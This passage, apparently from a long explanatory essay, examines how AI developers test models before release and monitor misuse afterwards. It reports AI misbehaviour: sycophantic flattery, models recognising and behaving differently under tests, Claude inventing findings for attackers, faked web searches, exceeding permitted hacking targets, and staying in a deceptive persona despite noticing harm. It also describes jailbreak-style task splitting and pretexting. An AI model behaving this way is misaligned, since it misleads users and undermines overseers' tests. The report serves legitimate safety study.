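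where C is the level of confidence and R is the chance of completing one mile without a death. For 95% confidence, n is 275 million miles, and the rule of three gives the same answer (3 ÷ 0.0000000109). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

Even that assumes a perfect record. If the cars killed people as often as human drivers do, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to measure the rate to within 20%, which would take 400 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers. Test driving can therefore settle questions about common harms but not about rare ones. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers needed other kinds of evidence, and that regulators should write rules they could change as they learned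 more. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that nobody may be able to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many are on the road.

AI developers have an advantage over carmakers, because a test conversation costs far less than a day's driving and they can run thousands at once. But a test car on a public road drives in real traffic, while testers or other models make up most test conversations.

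### When tests don't resemble use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of the conversations people will have after release. Ten thousand rewordings of the same 50 questions are not 10,000 independent tests, and a model can answer all of them safely while failing often on a subject the questions don't cover.

When OpenAI first released GPT-3, for example, it had prepared for propaganda but found medical spam. The company also expected people to write malicious software with Codex, its programming model. OpenAI admitted in 2022 that it had designed its usage rules and detection systems around the dangers it expected, and that it was slower to act on some misuse for which it had no clear policy. It also came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content might do more harm than the long articles it had worried about.

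Public benchmarks missed much of this misuse partly because of what they measured. Some covered one narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, while others grouped very different harms as "toxicity". Many used multiple-choice questions, although people used GPT-3 mainly to write. Developers now test for far more than they did, so this history is weak evidence of how much they miss today.

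A more recent failure was the April 2025 ChatGPT update, which flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks. It generally did well on fixed test sets, which cover subjects such as mathematics, programming and personality. The safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who had the new version with those of other users, and the users who had it seemed to like it.

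Some of the experts who try out each model by hand felt that this one's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk and its published rules for model behaviour discourage it. The company gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the experts' unease.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Over the weekend, staff watched early use and read user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and started to restore the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a fault that lasted a few days could reach a very large number of people.

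The company's early explanation was that several changes had combined badly. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that earned a thumbs-up from users, who sometimes prefer to be agreed with. The A/B test had much the same weakness, because it also measured whether people liked the answers. OpenAI missed the fault even though real users were talking to the model before its general release, because access to real use helps little if a company looks only at approval ratings.

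OpenAI already knew about this risk but had not made it a reason to stop a release. The AI newsletter Interconnects estimates that the company checked hundreds of signals, and notes that the hands-on testers sensed a problem. The programmer Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and A/B results over the testers' judgment. He is probably right, although a company would release very few updates if it delayed one whenever somebody felt uneasy. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over such concerns, even when the measurements look good.

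A change in how people used ChatGPT would have been harder to test for. OpenAI said that people had begun to rely on it for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier. This made flattery more dangerous, because a flattering answer could do much more harm to someone thinking of stopping their medication than to someone asking about a poem. Tests of the model alone could not have revealed that people had changed what they asked.

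### Models that recognise a test

Even a test on the right subject can give misleading results if the model detects that it is a test. Language models have acquired this ability without anyone programming it, whereas Volkswagen had to write software to detect emissions tests.

When evaluators tried to find out whether Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would agree with any political view a user expressed, the model replied that it thought they were testing it and asked them to be honest about it (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*). Such remarks appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment, most often when the scenario was strange. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but took the result as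 an urgent sign that its tests needed to be more realistic.

The 13% includes only suspicions the model stated. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study by OpenAI researchers, compared three measures of awareness in GPT-5.2. The researchers gave a separate copy of the model finished transcripts and asked whether each was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it thought someone was testing its conduct, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how others will grade or oversee it.

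| Conversations | Identified as a test when asked | Mentioned a test of its conduct | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming against developers | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench, a programming benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The model could identify nearly every test when asked, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Without being asked, it was much less likely to mention that it was being tested. Its actual awareness is probably somewhere between these measures, since a model may notice a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

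A hypothetical worst case shows how much this could distort test results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it recognizes 99% of tests, then 10,000 tests include only 100 that it classifies as real, and they produce about two failures. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, then 10,000 real conversations produce about 190 failures. The tests would understate the failure rate by a factor of about 95, and running more of them would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

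OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some tests. Anthropic has tried to measure the effect by suppressing the activity inside a model that corresponds to recognising a test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes the company's finding that this made Opus 4.6 modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, with limited effects on other tests. The model may therefore be easier to misuse in practice than Anthropic's tests suggested. Or suspicion may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real criminal. thezvi thinks it should be fairly easy to find out which is true.

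*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, records a similar pattern. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it cooperate more with misuse but had little effect on deception or attempts to gain power. Even with suppression, it misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without it. These experiments suggest that awareness has made some results look moderately better than they should, which is less alarming than the invented example. But they can't rule out a larger effect, because researchers may not have found and suppressed everything a model uses to recognise a test.

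The question became more pressing with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the targets it had permission to attack. OpenAI reports that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, while Astra never did. However, Transformer, a publication about AI, notes that Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than Sol. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found signs that Astra was aware of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples when it was reasoning at length.

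A fall from 48% to zero could mean that Astra respects limits better, that it recognises tests better, or both. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its technical report on the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company wrote that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should consider the results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

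### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Researchers have found ways to learn more from a limited number of tests. Under the rule of three, each test is simply a pass or a fail, but the chance of failure can differ between two requests that both pass. A model might refuse one dangerous request every time and another 999 times in 1,000. The second request is a sign that the model may fail after release, even if the developer happens to see only refusals.

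Jones and colleagues estimate this hidden chance of failure for each request, which they call the elicitation probability. They then measure how quickly the highest probabilities rise as they test more requests. The extremes of many kinds of data follow a regular pattern, so statisticians can use a few decades of records to estimate, for instance, the height of a once-in-a-century flood. If the worst requests follow such a pattern, a developer can use it to estimate how high the probabilities would get among more requests than it could test.

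For a request with elicitation probability p, the method calculates a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises as p rises. Jones and colleagues found that the highest score among n requests tends to increase linearly with ln n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger n.

A simplified example uses just two points. Suppose the most dangerous 1% of requests each have at least a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of getting harmful instructions, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). Going from the worst request in 100 to the worst in 1,000 has reduced the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. A straight line in ψ means that each further tenfold increase reduces it by another third:

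| Requests | Exponent | Chance that the worst request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1.7% |

A developer who had sent each of 1,000 requests once would probably have seen no failures. According to the forecast, one of 100,000 users is likely to find a request that causes a failure about once in 60 tries.

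Many weak requests can also add up to a large risk. The chance of at least one failure among n requests is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 requests each have a one-in-100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Jones and colleagues found this effect in their data, where the overall risk could be high even though no single request was very dangerous.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A Claude model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers used small subsets to forecast the worst result in much larger ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. Some forecasts missed by far more, and the average error was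 a factor of about 50.

An estimate that is off by a factor of ten may still be precise enough for a developer deciding on safeguards, who may only need to know whether a failure is likely to occur once a year or once an hour. The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

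Most of these trials measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate without generating whole answers. In a smaller, more realistic trial, they generated many answers to each request and searched them for a revealing keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also forecast whether different standing instructions would lead a model to choose answers that gave it more power or kept it from being switched off. These forecasts were fairly accurate, but the questions were multiple-choice, and a model may act differently when it can do more than pick an answer.

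The method has the same weakness as the rule of three, because it assumes that the test requests come from the same source as the later ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new uses for it. They checked the method's forecasts for at most 500,000 requests, so any claim about its accuracy for billions is an extrapolation. Researchers also have to define a failure before they can measure its probability, so the method could have estimated how often GPT-3 would write medical spam only if somebody had already thought of that use.

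### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to make tests resemble real use is to build them from records of it. OpenAI's researchers have a new model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations, a method they call deployment simulation. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has listed, and graders count the known kinds in the simulation and in real conversations after release.

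The researchers tried replay on about 1.3 million conversations that people had with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. They compared it with OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts, which are past requests that earlier models handled badly. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in seven. The gap narrows when smaller changes are included, with replay correct in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

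A much simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better overall. Replay was closer in eight of the 11 categories where rates had changed substantially, though a developer can't know in advance which categories those will be.

Replay's largest error was in forecasting what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and then behaves as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The previous model's rate of 11 would have been a much closer forecast.

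To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from the period when it was in use. This should have removed any errors caused by changes in what people asked. The largest errors remained, so most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

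This is the best evidence that developers can anticipate a good deal of ordinary use. People's requests apparently didn't change enough between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to make the forecasts much less accurate. But those models are closely related, and the researchers warn against assuming the same after a sudden increase in capability. Rates of misbehaviour also varied while a single model was in use, often by more than between successive models. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during those periods, which may explain some of the variation.

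Replay largely avoids the problem of evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 identified 5.12% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. Replay also gives developers some chance of finding faults they haven't imagined. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers say their audit would have found it before release. But they already knew about the fault when they checked, and it was fairly common.

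The audit of about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. Assuming the audit would notice any fault that occurred at least ten times in the sample, the researchers could rule out new faults with a rate above about 0.003%. At 10 million replies a day, a fault just below that limit would still occur almost 300 times a day.

OpenAI's researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, but afterwards improved their method and replaced them. They did this before looking at the results they were forecasting, which makes the test reasonably fair. They later corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures, and both corrections made replay look worse.

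Agents are harder to replay because their work depends on files and websites that change. Giving an unreleased model access to the real ones could also cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using the original session and a copy of the code from that time. When a model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost the same as guessing. These sessions came from OpenAI employees, whose work may be easier to reconstruct than a customer's. Sify reports that OpenAI later simulated more than 54,000 internal programming tasks with Astra, which produced about half as many of the more serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol.

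Outsiders can use public data for a weaker version. When the researchers replayed WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time. An independent tester could therefore check a developer's broad claims, but the developer would still have better evidence.

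### Requests that nobody has made yet

Replay keeps the user's words fixed and changes only the model's reply, so it can forecast how a model will respond but not what people will try to do with it. It might have caught the flattery of April 2025, which ordinary conversations were enough to bring out, if someone had counted flattery as a fault. It would not have caught Anthropic's keyword spammers, because a grader would have judged each reply harmless.

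The sample also leaves out some of the people most likely to cause trouble. OpenAI used conversations only from users who let the company improve its models with their data, so a careful fraudster could avoid being included by changing a setting. It excluded business accounts, too, along with software that connects directly to its models.

Simulations can also miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurred once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including it. The researchers suggest choosing more of the conversations likely to go wrong and correcting the estimate afterwards, much as Jones and colleagues concentrate on the worst requests. This could make rare failures easier to measure, provided they arise from the kinds of requests people already make.

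That condition no longer holds when a model gains a new capability. People don't ask a model to do what they know it can't, so conversations with the old model contain few examples of what they will ask the new one to do. When Anthropic gave Claude the ability to operate a computer, for instance, earlier chats could not have shown how spammers would use it. Testers can imagine such uses but have no record from which to estimate how common each will be.

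A developer can get the first such record by releasing the model to a small group. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes have volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch. Volunteers can reveal that a model is unpleasant or unreliable, but like a company's own employees, they are unlikely to use it as a criminal would.

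## Coordinated abuse that monitoring has caught

Even a volunteer who behaved like a criminal would reveal little about coordinated abuse. The harm comes from many accounts acting together, so developers have to find this kind of abuse in real traffic.

### Harmless requests in suspicious numbers

A shopkeeper and a spammer who ask for the same search-engine keywords get the same answer, so no test of the model can distinguish them. The spammer's request is harmful because of hundreds of other accounts, which don't exist before release. A developer could rehearse a spam operation with fake accounts, but that would test its monitoring instead of its model.

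Suppose that one kind of request normally appears once in a million conversations, and an analyst finds 300 examples from 200 new accounts in a sample of a million. If people make such requests independently, the number in a sample follows the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, unrelated events:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

Here k is the number of examples found and λ is the number expected, which is 1. The chance of finding exactly ten is about one in ten million. The chance of finding 300 is about one in 10^615, so the requests almost certainly have a common cause.

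An analyst who looks at thousands of clusters will also see some flukes. Among 10,000 kinds of request that each normally appear once in a million conversations, about 37 would appear five or more times by luck. The chance that any would appear ten or more times is only about 0.1%. A network must therefore contribute about ten conversations to the sample before the count alone is convincing. If the sample covers a tenth of all traffic, a network with fewer than about 100 conversations could easily escape notice.

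Similar requests from many new accounts can also have an innocent cause. Two hundred students given the same exercise might open accounts and send 300 similar requests, as might people who saw a prompt in a popular video. Investigators need facts about the accounts to distinguish these users from a spam operation. Students pay with different cards, log in from different places and go on to ask about other things, while a spam network's accounts may share a card, act at the same times and do nothing else.

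### Three networks on Claude

The keyword spammers Anthropic found fitted this description. Platformer reports that they appeared on Clio's map as a cluster separate from ordinary traffic, because the accounts did almost nothing except ask for keywords. The spammers worded their requests carefully, apparently to get past Anthropic's filters. The company already had spam classifiers and a list of words that spammers often use, but it noticed the network through Clio.

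A few authorised staff then reviewed the cluster and the accounts behind it, concluded that the accounts were working together, and removed them. Miles McCain, one of Clio's developers, told Platformer that the problem was generating keywords "across tons of accounts, abusively, for free".

Tamkin and colleagues describe two other networks that Clio uncovered. In one, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to get Claude to engage in sexually explicit role-play. Each conversation broke Anthropic's rules by itself, so a classifier could have caught them one at a time, and testers could have discovered that the prompt worked. Clio also showed that the accounts were connected. Anthropic doesn't usually close an account over a single piece of explicit content, but it closed these because they were breaking the rules systematically and together.

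In the other case, Clio revealed a large amount of traffic from several accounts that seemed to violate Anthropic's policies. Investigators found that the account holders were reselling access to Claude without permission, and removed them. A reseller's customers may make ordinary requests, so the breach is in who is using the account.

Tamkin and colleagues say that several of the attempts used formats that would have evaded software that searches for repeated text. For example, "List keywords for a garden shed shop" and "What would people type to find someone selling outdoor storage?" have no important words in common, but Clio would probably place them close together because it compares their meaning. A spammer can easily have software reword every request, but changing the meaning is much harder because the spammer still needs the keywords.

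The three cases are convincing examples of what clustering can find, but they don't show how quickly it works. Tamkin and colleagues don't say how many accounts or requests were involved, or how long any of the networks had been active.

### An espionage campaign in small steps

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. It calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it.

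The group's software divided each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own and gave them to separate copies of Claude. The operators also claimed to work for security companies and to be testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, sometimes at several operations per second, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its work.

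This deception worked long enough to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity led to its detection in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified the authorities and some of the affected organisations. The company later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

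The investigation lasted ten days. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts the group used or when the attacks began, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long detection took. It came too late to prevent some of the intrusions.

Testers could have anticipated part of this campaign. Pretending to be a security professional is an obvious trick for a red team to try, and a test of hacking skills can show what a model could do if the trick worked. GTG-1002 is therefore a weaker example of harm that testing can't find than the keyword spam is. But Anthropic couldn't have learned from any test that somebody was attacking 30 organisations that month.

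### Networks that copy Claude

Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, so people there often use resellers like those Clio found in 2024. By 2026 the resellers had become a much larger problem. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using such services to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Developers routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic says these companies broke its terms.

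Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges to the three companies, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of only about 700 per account. One typical request told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which plenty of ordinary customers might want. It was suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

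Anthropic also saw that DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. But resellers make such clues harder to interpret. One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers.

It is unclear how long most of these campaigns ran before they were detected. Anthropic says only that it noticed MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still active, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges, so unless many of those took place while Anthropic was watching, even this relatively early discovery came after a great deal of copying.

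Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes larger campaigns:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
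| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |

In February, Anthropic had attributed only 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies may have copied more since then, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising their accounts, but either way, exposing them did not stop them.

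At its peak, Alibaba's copying campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or up to about 860 per account. Bans didn't end it quickly. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to a single organisation so that it can act against them all together. It also blocks requests that it confidently links to copying, and can require suspicious users to prove their identity.

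According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. During the investigation, Anthropic therefore saw confidential material, including working passwords and an employer's internal documents, from people who thought they were using another company's model.

Model copying harms Anthropic's business most directly, which gives the company a strong reason to look for it. Anthropic argues that the public is also at risk, because a copied model can gain dangerous abilities without Claude's safeguards. The company also has a political interest, because it supports American restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China and cites the copying as a reason to keep them. These interests are a reason for someone outside Anthropic to check its figures, though they don't show that the figures are wrong.

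### Fraud that other companies helped to find

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for several kinds of fraud. Its members posed as romantic partners, investment experts, gambling companies and police officers. Some of their requests, such as those for forged passports and legal notices, were plainly suspicious. But they also used ChatGPT to translate conversations and write staff announcements, as many honest businesses do.

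OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp, one of the services the scammers used to contact people. OpenAI banned the accounts and passed information to other companies and the authorities. The tip supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for placing defences where attacks arrive, since a messaging company may receive complaints that an AI developer never sees.

The scammers' messages suggested that they had dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify the losses. It also didn't publish the number of accounts or say how long the network had used ChatGPT. A reader asked about the length of use in a comment on *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026), a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier. The length matters because a ban after one week would be much better evidence for monitoring than a ban after a year.

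A fraud that Anthropic investigated in April 2026 was harder to recognise from individual conversations. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised the people on them as real, although about three-quarters of the profiles were Claude playing a character. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 of these characters exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. The studio also hired real people to make video calls to keep customers from becoming suspicious.

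Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app. Anthropic says that no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money. A user of an honest companion app might have an almost identical conversation, but would know that the companion was software. In a few cases, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but still replied in character, even to people who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

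The instructions told the characters never to admit that they were automated, and testers could have checked whether Claude would obey. But they couldn't have learned from its answers that the apps had promised human partners. Anthropic banned the accounts and gave evidence to Apple, Google and the AI companies whose models had done other jobs for the studio. Anthropic doesn't say how long the apps had been running before those two weeks.

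### What outsiders can check

Developers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are the most notable and novel it has found and aren't typical misuse, so they can't show which kinds of abuse are most common. A larger set of cases is also unrepresentative if it includes only people who were caught. Anthropic has studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. This can show how those attackers behaved, but attackers who weren't caught may have behaved differently.

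The companies also depend heavily on what criminals tell their models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) estimates that another Cambodian operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but warns that its main evidence is the scammers' own messages. Public warnings from the FBI and at least one impersonated firm supported the evidence for a separate scam that used fake law firms.

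Operators may exaggerate to their bosses as well. In October 2026, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that had mostly used ChatGPT to write reports on an influence campaign in Latin America. The campaign ran a fake research centre whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators had asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. OpenAI couldn't corroborate everything the operators claimed, and didn't disclose the number of accounts or who was ultimately responsible.

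There was outside support for one of the operators' claims, that they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet had reported that one such event took place, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A Polish report about the event then prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that the operatives had used AI to save work and that this helped get them caught.

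Journalists could check more of an earlier accusation. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) linked a group of Russian ChatGPT accounts to the International Burke Institute, which describes itself as an expert community based in Israel. Fortune (2026) contacted a woman listed as an author on the institute's website, and she hadn't known it was using her name. Some of the other listed experts had died before the institute was founded. The institute rejected the suggestion that it wasn't a legitimate think tank.

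Fortune's findings are good evidence that the website was misleading. But only OpenAI had the records connecting the website to the ChatGPT accounts, so Fortune could not independently check that connection. The same limit applies to Anthropic's public report on the GTG-1002 campaign, which contains no technical evidence, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other security teams could have compared with their own logs. The September 2026 report is easier to check because it lists web addresses and a server used by the dating apps.

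Independent criticism of these reports has mostly been brief. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic makes claims that "cannot be verified" and that journalists repeat them uncritically. An unnamed user's post is weak evidence, but outsiders can verify only a small part of what either company reports.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that one operation tried to stir up hatred of data centres but "achieved basically nothing". OpenAI needs data centres, so it benefits if the public associates opposition to them with China. It may still have been right to ban the accounts, but bans are a poor measure of how much harm a company has prevented.

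Some people continue elsewhere. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan an influence operation against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later reports suggested that the operation had gone ahead without it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that such groups increasingly seem to use several companies' models. Others return under new names. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a service that gave biology researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, and the operator was back within days.

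Nobody knows how many networks the developers have missed, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove that a kind of abuse is absent. Networks may also run for a long time before they are exposed. The Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 used ChatGPT to polish articles by seven fictitious journalists and pitch them to editors. CNA reports that about a dozen outlets carried nearly 100 of the articles from July 2025 onwards. If the operators used ChatGPT from the start, they did so for more than a year.

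Developers could at least estimate how many networks they miss, with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose Clio finds 40 networks in a year, tips from other companies lead to 30, and 12 are on both lists. Clio has found 12 of the 30 networks in the tips, or 40%. If it finds the same share of all networks, there are about 100 in total. The two lists together contain 58, so about 42 would be on neither.

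This calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a network more likely to be on the other. But a careless network is easier to find by either method and a careful one may evade both, so the true number missed would probably be higher than the estimate. A company could get another estimate by paying testers to run harmless imitation networks on its live product without telling its investigators. If the investigators found 12 of 20, they would have missed 40% of the imitations, though real criminals may hide better than the testers.

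## What monitoring finds and misses during launches and elections

A developer knows least about how people will use its model when releasing a new capability. The lack of earlier records weakens both its tests and its monitoring. Analysts can recognise 300 requests for search-engine keywords as abnormal because they know roughly how many to expect, but nobody knows what normal use of a new capability looks like.

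An election creates a similar problem without any change to the model. For a few weeks, people ask the model for different things, and a false claim about polling stations does more damage the day before a vote than a year earlier. Before the 2024 elections, Anthropic predicted "surprising uses of AI systems" that the developers had not anticipated, and said it was building methods to find them.

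### Claude at the computer

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes how the model follows a user's instructions by moving a cursor, clicking and typing. A model with these abilities can post a fake review as well as write one.

Anthropic's red team had looked for dangers before the launch, but the company didn't expect it to find them all. Afterward, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations in which it had operated a computer, and ran Clio on a large sample of them. Tamkin and colleagues write that the safety team used the results to refine its safeguards, understand the harms better and act against accounts that broke the rules.

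Tamkin and colleagues don't say what the harms were, how many accounts were involved or which safeguards changed. This is probably because they withhold all results from traffic through Anthropic's API, the connection that lets developers build Claude into their own software. An undated Anthropic help page, *What personal data will be processed by Computer use?*, limits the computer use feature to API customers. Business customers may want those results withheld, but outsiders can't tell whether Clio found anything at this launch that the red team had missed.

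### Summaries of summaries

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes another system that Anthropic used to monitor the same feature. Its main example is a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers by faking interest in their adverts. A classifier that scores one exchange at a time would pass every click in either case.

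The system works in four steps:

1. Claude summarises each exchange. An exchange can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and the summary reduces it to a few hundred. It records what the user seemed to want and any effects on the real world.
2. Claude reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report cites exchanges that illustrate it.
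3. Claude assigns the report to a level of harm, using written definitions and examples. The level determines whether staff review it.
4. A reviewer reads the report. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer opens the cited exchanges and a random sample of others, and can then warn or ban the user.

Suppose a click farm produces 300 exchanges of 100,000 tokens each. The total of 30 million tokens is far too many for Claude to read at once, but a 300-token summary of each exchange brings it down to 90,000. The random sample in the last step is a sensible precaution because Claude might cite only the exchanges that support its conclusion.

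Claude has instructions to look for a list of harms and to flag anything else that is plainly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover. This is better evidence that monitoring can catch unlisted harms than anything Tamkin and colleagues report from the launch. Still, this danger was foreseeable, and Sumers and colleagues don't say who made the attempts or whether any succeeded.

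Anthropic's safety staff compared a sample of the summaries with the original exchanges. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for deciding whether an exchange was harmful. The sample included the company's own red-teaming as well as real use. Sumers and colleagues also measured how well the system classified users' overall behaviour, which matters more, but don't publish the figures.

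Apart from the work of known red-teamers, the worst behaviour that monitoring found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Claude regularly refused requests that broke the rules. These results are reassuring about the first few months, when the feature was still experimental, but they can't rule out abuse that the summaries didn't show.

### The 2024 American election

For the US election in November 2024, Anthropic chose conversations by subject. A small Claude model read each conversation in a sample and judged whether it related to American politics, voting or the election, "even if only loosely". Clio then grouped the conversations that did.

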